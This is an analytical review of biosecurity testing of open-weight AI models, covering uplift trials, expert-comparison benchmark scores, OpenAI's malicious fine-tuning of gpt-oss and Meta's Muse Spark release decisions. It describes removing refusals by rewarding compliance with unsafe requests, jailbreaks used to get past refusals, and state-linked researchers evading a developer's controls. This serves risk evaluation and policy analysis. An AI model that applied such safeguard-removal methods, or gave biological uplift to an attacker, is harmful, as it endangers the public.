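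Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company considers its five cases evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work and evade its controls to get them, but not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence because Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries. The evidence also fits the company's argument for verifying users and retaining their data.

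When one company blocked the requests, the work moved to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of those were open-weight, but if a researcher had been running an open-weight model privately, no developer would have seen the requests.

### Open-weight models and the age of the evidence

Nearly all the larger trials used closed models. The fullest recent results for open models come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the American developer Reflection compares its model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All the tests in the table come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the human scores are its reference points for experts.

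| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Interpreting research findings | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% |

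The lowest-scoring of the 13 models got 48.3 per cent on the pathogen test. The virology questions differ from the original set, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But anyone can now download a model that beats experts by a margin at least as wide as the one that caused concern in 2025. Three of the open models also succeeded in every attempt at a DNA-planning task from the collection that Zhang and colleagues used. In their trial, novices averaged 78 per cent on that task with mid-2025 models and 17 per cent without them.

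Many of these models also answer dangerous questions without being modified. Reflection gave each model 398 high-risk biology requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 per cent, but none of the other ten refused more than 35.9 per cent.

In a small trial, Reflection gave 20 volunteers without a science background five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which Gopal and colleagues had also chosen in 2023. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist scored the plans and gave 17 of the 20 a zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, with most of the difference due to one Kimi user who scored 56.

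Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zero scores support that for typical users, but ten people per model is too few to estimate how often someone like the high scorer would turn up. With a pandemic virus, the exceptional user matters most. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it can't measure how much either model added. Beam's average may be lower partly because it refuses more readily, and an attacker could train away those refusals.

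The laboratory evidence is even older. Brent and McKelvey questioned models from 2024, and Hong's participants used models from the summer of 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Hong's trial with the open-weight models of 2026. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

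## Biology tests behind open releases, from Llama 3.1 to gpt-oss

Developers had to decide whether to publish their models before most of this evidence existed, so they ran their own tests. Three open releases came with public accounts of that testing: Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025, and Meta's Code World Model in September 2025. For Llama 3.1, Meta compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, but by late 2025 both companies were justifying release partly by pointing to what other open models could already do.

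### Llama 3.1 against the internet

Llama 3.1 405B was the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a test of the family in which Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet. The others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists in CBRN weapons and explosives helped to design the study.

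Access to the model made no significant difference to the teams' performance. This held separately for biological and chemical plans, and for the 405B and smaller 70B models. Meta concluded that publishing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of a biological or chemical attack. In effect, Meta treated a model as safe to publish if people planned no better with it than with the internet alone.

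This was a better design than Gopal and colleagues' Llama 2 hackathon, which had no internet-only group. The extra tools also made it a fair test of how much the model could help. But splitting the teams by type of weapon leaves fewer teams in each comparison, so Meta could more easily have missed a modest effect on biological plans than one across the whole study.

Nobody tried to carry out the plans either, a gap that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies in planning studies generally. The absence of better plans is weak evidence about how much a model would help somebody whose experiment had just failed.

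Brent and McKelvey later questioned the same 405B model and judged its guidance on recovering poliovirus accurate. They warn that flawed safety assessments can create a false sense of security. Their finding and Meta's could both be right, because a model may give accurate guidance that a patient reader could also find online. Only Meta's study tried to measure how much the model helps beyond what is available online.

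A more serious omission was that Meta did not test what the model could do after an attacker modified it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of earlier open releases, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They write that those developers reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. That description doesn't do justice to Meta's planning study, but the criticism applies to that study too. If Llama refused any of the teams' questions, the result partly measured refusals, and Gopal and colleagues had already shown that anyone could cheaply train a model to stop refusing.

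Publicly reported testing seems to have got worse before it improved. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, found no CBRN results in the model card for Llama 4. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a commentary on the gpt-oss release, complains that neither Meta nor DeepSeek had ever visibly asked what malicious fine-tuning would do to its models.

### gpt-oss and malicious fine-tuning

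OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025 and concentrated its testing on the larger, gpt-oss-120b. Most amateurs can't afford the hardware for the very largest open models, but gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so cost is much less of an obstacle.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a capability threshold called "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that lets them create known biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss-120b fell below that threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

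Wallace and colleagues began by defining a hypothetical attacker with machine-learning skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do extensive further training on a published one.

The team then did what such an attacker might do, in two stages. It first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a reward. The team rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science test.

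In the second stage, the team tried to make the model better at biology. They trained it to search the web while reasoning, and gave it biology questions, material prepared with specialists, and practice at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. In early experiments, the model had trailed experts most on protocols. OpenAI never published the resulting weights.

Written tests of a maliciously fine-tuned model still have their other limits. Most questions cover harmless laboratory work as a proxy for dangerous work, and nobody used the fine-tuned model in a laboratory.

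### How the fine-tuned model scored

OpenAI relied mainly on four tests of its own. The tacit-knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to anyone without contacts or experience in the field. The long-form test covers five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. In ProtocolQA, the model has to identify what is wrong with an altered version of a published laboratory protocol. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with unpublished protocols that scientists had used themselves.

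The model scores below are percentages from Papernotes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which lists the values in the paper's charts. The expert figures come from OpenAI.

| Test | Experts | gpt-oss, original | gpt-oss, fine-tuned | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 |
| Long-form questions | about 20 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 |
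| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 |

The o3 in the table is OpenAI's closed model from early 2025, tested with its refusals removed and web browsing enabled. OpenAI tested the two Chinese open models without browsing or fine-tuning, but used jailbreaks to get past their refusals on the long-form test.

The original gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. Once it stopped refusing, it did far better than the experts, as did every other model. So the test closest to weapon-making offers no reassurance about what an attacker could extract. The last two rows are reassuring, because all the models did worse than experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

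The fine-tuned model trailed o3 on all four tests in these figures. Wallace and colleagues write that it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, while o3 is ahead in OpenAI's model card, but the gap is too small to matter much either way. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outscored the open models, though its lead over Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge was slight and its differences from the open models on the long-form questions were within the noise. On TroubleshootingBench, even the original gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead over them. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier was a judgment that the lead was small.

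SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. According to Papernotes, it scored 53.6 per cent to o3's 49.0 on handling dangerous pathogens, and 47.9 to o3's 54.8 on the most specialised biology. SecureBio, whose assessment also included manual testing, still found gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

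Timing affected the answer to OpenAI's second question, and the case for releasing the same weights would have been weaker a few weeks earlier. When SecureBio did its work, the best available open model was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat. Kimi K2 and another Chinese model, Qwen3 Thinking, came out partway through the evaluation. OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss and cited their progress as the reason its own model did not significantly advance the state of the art.

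### The High threshold and o3's rating

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology, even after fine-tuning with the company's own methods. Wallace and colleagues thought release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

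Much of the argument depends on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below High. If OpenAI had rated o3 too leniently, the gpt-oss rating would have the same error.

That rating was open to question. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed the fine-tuning method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss therefore scored a little below a model that was itself close to the threshold. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI had also started treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High.

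Outsiders can't tell exactly where that threshold lies. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. It described its ratings as holistic judgements based on test results, threat models and available safeguards, among other things. If the safeguards on OpenAI's own service influenced o3's rating, that rating would be a poor guide to the risk of an open model.

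Whether a model performs above expert level also depends on which expert score it is compared with. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model OpenAI tested scored below 80 per cent, the score for the answers experts chose most often, but above 63 per cent, the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile.

OpenAI can fairly reply that the case for gpt-oss doesn't depend on o3 alone. The fine-tuned model scored about half as well as experts on ProtocolQA and about eleven points below the experts' score on TroubleshootingBench. If novices fail mainly because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong, those shortfalls matter whatever rating o3 deserved. But this argument relies heavily on two tests, and one outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave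 a major gap.

The inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave the decision limited support, because the closed models it tested were presumably at least as capable as gpt-oss.

### Whether OpenAI found the worst case

Fine-tuning by a developer shows only what that developer managed to get out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. Attackers will also still have access to the weights when better training methods and biological software become available, while the evaluation could test only the methods of 2025.

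The study excluded some attackers. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the result. Even if the company intended no harm, its customers or rivals could download a much more capable biological assistant than the one OpenAI tested. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticizes developers for often leaving their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated. OpenAI did better, stating its assumptions clearly enough for METR to point out what they excluded.

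OpenAI had invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to look for weaknesses before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data on protocol errors and a new troubleshooting test whose answers were not online. But OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR also needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account, though it says the process did not change its conclusions.

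The strongest evidence that OpenAI got close to the limit is that the last step, extra biology training, achieved little. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. By Papernotes' figures, the biology training then added only 0.3 points on tacit knowledge, 4.6 on the long-form questions, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at the same question didn't help. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

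Small gains could also mean that the data were poor. No experiment here rules out that an attacker with better data might get further. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Taken strictly, this means that test results could never justify publishing a capable model. A more moderate reading is that a developer should leave a margin between the highest score it can produce and the level it considers dangerous. OpenAI did not publish its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how wide that margin was.

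OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing risk. OpenAI did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

### Code World Model

Seven weeks after gpt-oss, Meta released Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) first published on 24 September 2025, makes a simpler argument than OpenAI's. Meta ran its model and three popular open models through the same tests. Its model generally performed at or below their level, so Meta concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

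The table gives some of the biology scores as percentages. Meta's BioProtocol test uses harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. BioLP-Bench tests whether models can find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail.

| Test | Experts | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 22.0 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
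| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0 | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| Meta's BioProtocol test | none given | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| BioLP-Bench | none given | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

Code World Model roughly matched human experts on the first three tests. A rule based on absolute ability might have called for more investigation, but the result didn't matter under Meta's rule because people could already download a better model.

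Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Stein-Perlman called this "totally wrong", because one expert can publish an altered model for others to use. OpenAI had assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. The two companies were assessing the same kind of release less than two months apart.

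Stein-Perlman also conceded that the omission might not change the result. Models rarely refuse the questions in these tests, so removing refusals would barely affect the scores. In Meta's two in-house tests, for example, gpt-oss refused only 3 to 4 per cent of the questions, and refusal rates were low overall. Attackers can fine-tune the rival models too, and would probably start with a stronger one. Meta said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

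A comparison of this kind also demands less of the tests. A developer can show that one model is weaker than another by testing both in the same way, provided that neither has more hidden ability than the other. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, because the developer has to bring out everything the model can do. Stein-Perlman recalls that outside researchers once raised a score on one of Meta's cybersecurity tests from 5 per cent to 100 per cent by letting the model reason step by step and use tools.

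### Risk that rises in small steps

The main weakness of such comparisons is the shifting baseline. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it beats the best open model by no more than $\delta$ points, a margin too small to count as significant. After $n$ releases that each use the whole margin, the best score has risen by

$$n\delta.$$

With a margin of three points, five releases add 15 points.

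On virology, pathogens and molecular biology, the best open models in Reflection's 2026 comparison scored 12 to 16 points higher than gpt-oss had in Meta's 2025 tests. A developer in 2026 could therefore release a model that scored about that much higher than gpt-oss and still claim it was no worse than what was already available. The increases are approximate because different companies ran the tests, and they don't show whether open models improved in small steps or a few large ones.

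Meta's version of the rule is stricter than OpenAI's. If a model really is no better than existing ones on any relevant ability, publishing it can't raise the highest level of ability available. OpenAI required only that gpt-oss not *significantly* advance the frontier, which allows a small rise each time. Measurement error makes this difference less clear, because Meta's scores on the pathogen test have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a somewhat better model could pass as an equal one.

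Even the strict version lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, because once one company publishes a stronger model, tested or not, the others may release models at the same level. Meta's results include a small example. Code World Model beat both Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder on BioLP-Bench, so without gpt-oss it would have had the highest score on that test. On the other tests in the table it would have passed anyway, so gpt-oss probably didn't change the decision.

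Test scores can also miss ways a new model makes misuse easier. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may differ in how easily people can run or fine-tune them, and in how often they make things up. A model that scores no better than its rivals but runs on a cheap computer could give many more people the same ability.

The argument for the rule is that withholding a model weaker than those already available prevents no attacks and only deprives its legitimate users. This holds for a single decision, as long as the new model really adds nothing. But a developer can't use the rule to decide that open models as a whole have become too capable.

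Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. OpenAI's first question addresses absolute risk, because the High threshold stays the same when a rival publishes a stronger model, unless OpenAI changes it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a later model, also considers both risk thresholds and models of similar ability.

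OpenAI's fixed High threshold and its comparison with existing models both supported releasing gpt-oss. The two tests will conflict once some open model reaches High, since the threshold would then count against releasing another model of that strength while the comparison would favour it. Wallace and colleagues thought in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

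## Muse Spark and other release decisions since gpt-oss

In April 2026, Meta rated a new model, Muse Spark, high risk for chemical and biological weapons, but also found that an existing open-weight model did about as well on the biology tasks behind that rating. Judging Muse Spark by a fixed threshold therefore conflicted with judging it by comparison with rivals. Meta kept the model's weights private. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Muse Spark, and on 15 October it published the weights of a later version of Muse Spark.

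### Meta's rules for a high-risk model

Meta made these decisions under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a policy it had just revised. The policy lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. Three of the outcomes involve biological or chemical weapons: small groups with low or moderate skill obtain medium-impact weapons, skilled groups make weapons as dangerous as any already known, or skilled groups develop biological weapons with new properties.

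A model is high risk if releasing it without safeguards could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. Meta can release such a model only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the same standards cover open and closed releases. A high rating therefore makes publishing a model's weights hard to justify, though it doesn't forbid it, because Meta can't rely on monitoring or refusals after release.

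This standard is stricter than the one Meta used for Code World Model. The policy covers outcomes that attackers could not achieve without general-purpose AI, so a rival's stronger open model doesn't make a high-risk model acceptable. But Meta also tests comparable models to anticipate risks, which leaves some room for the older practice of judging a release against rivals' models.

Either Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, or its director of alignment and risk makes the release decision. Wang is therefore responsible both for Meta's progress in AI and for judging whether its models are too dangerous to release.

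### What the April tests found

On written tests, Muse Spark did far better than human experts and about as well as the leading closed models. It scored 49.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where virologists had scored 22.1, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta didn't think such scores could establish whether the model would help an attacker, because ordinary research uses the same knowledge and nobody knows how high a model must score before it makes an attack easier.

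Meta and the AI company Faculty wrote 44 harder tasks, each based on a step that would otherwise stop or delay an attacker. Sixteen concerned biological weapons, from acquiring an agent to releasing it. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and used a jailbreak to get past its remaining refusals. It then scored up to ten answers per task against a marking guide written by specialists. An average of at least half the available points counted as "possibly enabling", and 70 per cent or more as "likely enabling".

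Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 8 of the 16 biological tasks. The best of three open-weight models, none of which Meta named, reached it on 9, and the other two reached it on 4 of 16 and 4 of 14. On the 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an attack, Muse Spark and the best open model each reached the mark on 12.

A difference of one task in sixteen means very little, and the marking was imperfect. Meta had the best open model grade every answer, including the model's own. Specialists also disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attempt, so Meta left fatal mistakes out of the scores. An answer could therefore earn most of the points and still fail in practice. But the models had no internet access or other tools, and Meta considered the results a lower bound.

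Meta concluded that it could not rule out Muse Spark contributing substantially to a biological or chemical attack, and rated the model high risk. It then added safeguards to Meta AI, the assistant that runs on the model. In a test by SecureBio, Meta AI refused 98 per cent of 501 hazardous biology requests. Meta also set up systems to deter persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time. With these safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

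### Whether biology kept the weights private

Meta's tests assumed a closed release, so the high rating may not be why Meta withheld the weights. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because users would not have the weights. It concentrated on the threats most relevant to its own app and put off a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon until a later deployment required one.

Under its policy, Meta chooses which tests to run partly based on how it plans to release a model. It therefore seems to have planned a closed release first and then tested the model for it. Meta tested versions of the model throughout training, so early results could have influenced that plan, but the April report doesn't present biology as the reason for keeping the weights private.

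Meta had also signalled the change about nine months before Muse Spark came out. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He gave safety as the reason, but was discussing superintelligence in general rather than the results of any biology test.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, from Muse Spark. A compressed version runs on a home computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, explains why Meta released it. Meta did not consider the model capable enough for its policy to apply, but assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated its chemical and biological risk moderate or lower.

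The table combines the scores from that card and the April report. All are percentages from Meta's own tests. The expert scores are the reference points that SecureBio and others have used.

| Model | Developer | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 33 | 31 | 22.1 |
| Muse Spark, April version | Meta | 54.4 | 55.7 | 49.7 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 41.5 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
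| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 41.2 | 44.9 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 45.1 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 58.9 | 59.6 | 48.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | Google | 50.6 | 54.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 45.9 | 48.7 | 33.7 |

Muse Glimmer beat human experts on all three tests, so its low rating can't mean it lacks expert knowledge. Meta argued that the model was unlikely to enable new threats because it was roughly level with others of its size and weaker than larger open models. Meta had used the same reasoning for Code World Model. The argument doesn't depend on Kimi K3, whose weights had come out two weeks earlier, because Muse Glimmer also scored below the older Kimi K2.5 on all three tests.

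Meta also ran its 16 biological weapons tasks, or a version of them, and again arrived at a rating of moderate or lower. This is better evidence than the comparison because it concerns what the model can do rather than what is already available. But the card refers readers to the Muse Spark report for its methods, and Meta ran the tests in that report on the assumption that users could not get the weights, whereas anyone can download Muse Glimmer and train it further.

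### Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, it also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Meta published them a little over nine weeks later. The model, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters and is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, so its weights differ from those of the model Meta tested in April.

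Meta had tested other versions in between. In June and July it again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. By July it could not rule out high risk from cyberattacks either. Even so, it gave outside developers access to version 1.1 through its paid service, where it could still monitor them and revoke their access.

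In October, Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had received additional safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement gives no biology scores. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon".

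Under the April policy, the model could have qualified in one of two ways. Meta could have found version 1.2 less dangerous than 1.1, which would be surprising in a newer model unless Meta had deliberately removed some biological knowledge. Or Meta could have rated the model high risk again and judged that the safeguards inside the weights were enough. That would be a much stronger claim than the one it made in April, when account monitoring was part of the protection. The thresholds may also have changed, since Meta was by then using a policy with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement doesn't make clear which happened.

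Safeguards inside the weights also have to survive further training. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), software for fine-tuning the model was available on the day of the release. The software included tools for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had used to remove gpt-oss's refusals. Such tools have many legitimate uses, and skilled attackers could manage without them, but a convincing safety case for Muse Spark Open would have to address malicious fine-tuning.

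The hardware needed to run the model is expensive but obtainable. Meta advertises that the whole model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. This weakens the argument that the largest open models are useful only to well-resourced attackers, although fine-tuning a model of that size still takes far more computing power than running it.

### Why Meta changed course

Data filtering probably doesn't explain the change, because Meta was already filtering its training data in April. The extra safety training may have made Meta more comfortable with publishing, but Meta promised the weights in August, just after it found high risk in version 1.1.

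Rivals' releases are a more plausible explanation. In April, the best-known Chinese open model in Meta's comparison, Kimi K2.5, trailed Muse Spark by 2 to 9 points on the three written tests. By August, Kimi K3 was ahead of the April version of Muse Spark on two of them and less than two points behind on the third. By then, publishing a model of similar strength would have added less to what an attacker could already download. Version 1.2 may be stronger than the April version, so the comparison is approximate.

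But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the results on the 16 biological weapons tasks, which Meta considered more direct evidence of danger than the written tests. An open model had already matched Muse Spark on these tasks in April. If Meta was deciding based on how much risk releasing the weights would add, it had much the same argument for releasing them then.

The commercial explanation fits the timing better. Fortune (2026) observed that the Llama models had given Meta influence over other developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. After the disappointing reception of Llama 4, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, and rebuilt its AI laboratories. Having just spent that much, Meta had an obvious reason not to give its first new model to competitors. *Life After Llama*, a commentary on the April release, connects Muse Spark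 with Meta's ambitions for its own products.

By August, Meta had a different commercial problem, as it was struggling to stand out from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the return to open weights as another attempt to repair its AI strategy. Chinese companies also dominated open models. According to Lambert's count in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam. Wang said the centre of open development should remain in the United States, and welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Meta's model.

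Meta also continued to withhold the weights of its best model. On 12 October, three days before it published Muse Spark Open, it launched the stronger Muse Wonder only through its own services (Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026)). It had released version 1.3 of Muse Spark in early September and would not say whether it would publish those weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta had therefore already replaced the model it gave away, which lowered the commercial cost of publishing it.

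Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that, according to Wang, Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. A cautious developer would also hold back its strongest model, because this gives outsiders time to find problems in a closed model before an older version is released openly and can no longer be recalled. The pattern is therefore consistent with both motives, and Meta may well have had both.

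Commercial strategy probably decided whether Meta published the weights, while the biology tests mainly affected which safeguards it added. The tests may also have influenced Meta's choice of a small model for the first release, or accounted for some of the nine weeks before the second release. This reading would be wrong if Meta had planned to publish Muse Spark in April and stopped after seeing the biology results.

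### Rival open models in Meta's tests

Meta's reports are also useful as an outside check on models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. Meta competes with these companies, but at least one of its scores is close to another developer's result. Reflection's own molecular biology score for Kimi K3 is less than half a point from Meta's.

Google's Gemma4-31B outscored the far larger Kimi K2.5 on all three tests in the table, slightly on human pathogens and by wider margins on the other two. If small models keep catching up like this, hardware costs will protect against misuse only briefly after a large model comes out.

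In the April report, Meta also tested Kimi K2.5 and other models on five tasks that required specialised biological software, such as predicting which mutations would damage a bacterial enzyme. By the scores in Meta's chart, Kimi K2.5 averaged about 43 out of 100, close to Muse Spark's 46 but well behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both scored nearly 60. On ProtocolQA, Kimi K2.5 got 79.5 per cent and Muse Spark 87.3. Both ProtocolQA scores are much higher than the ones that reassured OpenAI in 2025, but the two sets aren't comparable, because Meta used multiple-choice questions and counted only those a model attempted.

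The models differed much more in what they would refuse. In the SecureBio test where Meta AI refused 98 per cent of requests, Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 13.3 per cent. SecureBio had also marked 63 of the virology questions and 87 of the pathogen questions as ones a model should decline. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 declined none of them, while Meta AI declined 86.7 per cent of the virology questions and 94.3 per cent of the pathogen questions. The comparison somewhat favours Meta, because Meta AI was tested as a complete service and the other two as bare models. Still, Kimi K2.5 would have been more likely from the start to help a malicious user with no technical skill.

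Meta ran these tests on models that were already public, so the results can't show what Moonshot, DeepSeek, Google or Alibaba knew about biological risk when they published the weights.

### How often a biology result changed the decision

Meta and OpenAI have publicly described six release decisions: Llama 3.1, gpt-oss, Code World Model, Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. They published the weights in five of them. The public record on these decisions does not show that a biology result stopped either company from publishing weights it had intended to publish.

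Biology results had smaller effects. Meta added refusals and monitoring to its assistant because of the April rating, and OpenAI's findings on gpt-oss supported a release the company already wanted to make.

The count probably understates the influence of biology, because a company that abandons a planned release has little reason to announce it. Developers can also act before they have a test result, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data. Where the tests came out well, nobody can tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Muse Spark comes closest to showing what happens after a bad result. Meta got one in April and again in June and July, but by August it had promised to publish the next version.

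## Open models trained on genetic and protein sequences

People can misuse a chatbot for fraud, propaganda or hacking as well as for biology. A biological sequence model learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so it can't write a phishing email or break into a network. The main reason for withholding one, and almost the only argument based on misuse, is that it might help someone design a more dangerous virus or toxin.

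DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, and a protein is a chain of about twenty kinds of amino acids, so software can treat either as a string of letters. A model is trained to fill in letters missing from real sequences. Sequences that don't work tend to die out, so a model that learns which sequences are likely in nature also learns something about which ones function. Researchers use these models to predict whether a mutation will be harmful, or to write new sequences.

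The best-known DNA model is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released with the chip company NVIDIA in February 2025. Its training data came from more than 128,000 genomes. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 was over 90 per cent accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Arc published the weights, the code and the training data.

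### Phages and cancer drugs

Scientists have used Evo 2 to help design bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. They trained the model further on phage genomes and tested 285 of the resulting designs. Sixteen multiplied and stopped the target bacteria from growing without affecting unrelated strains, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year.

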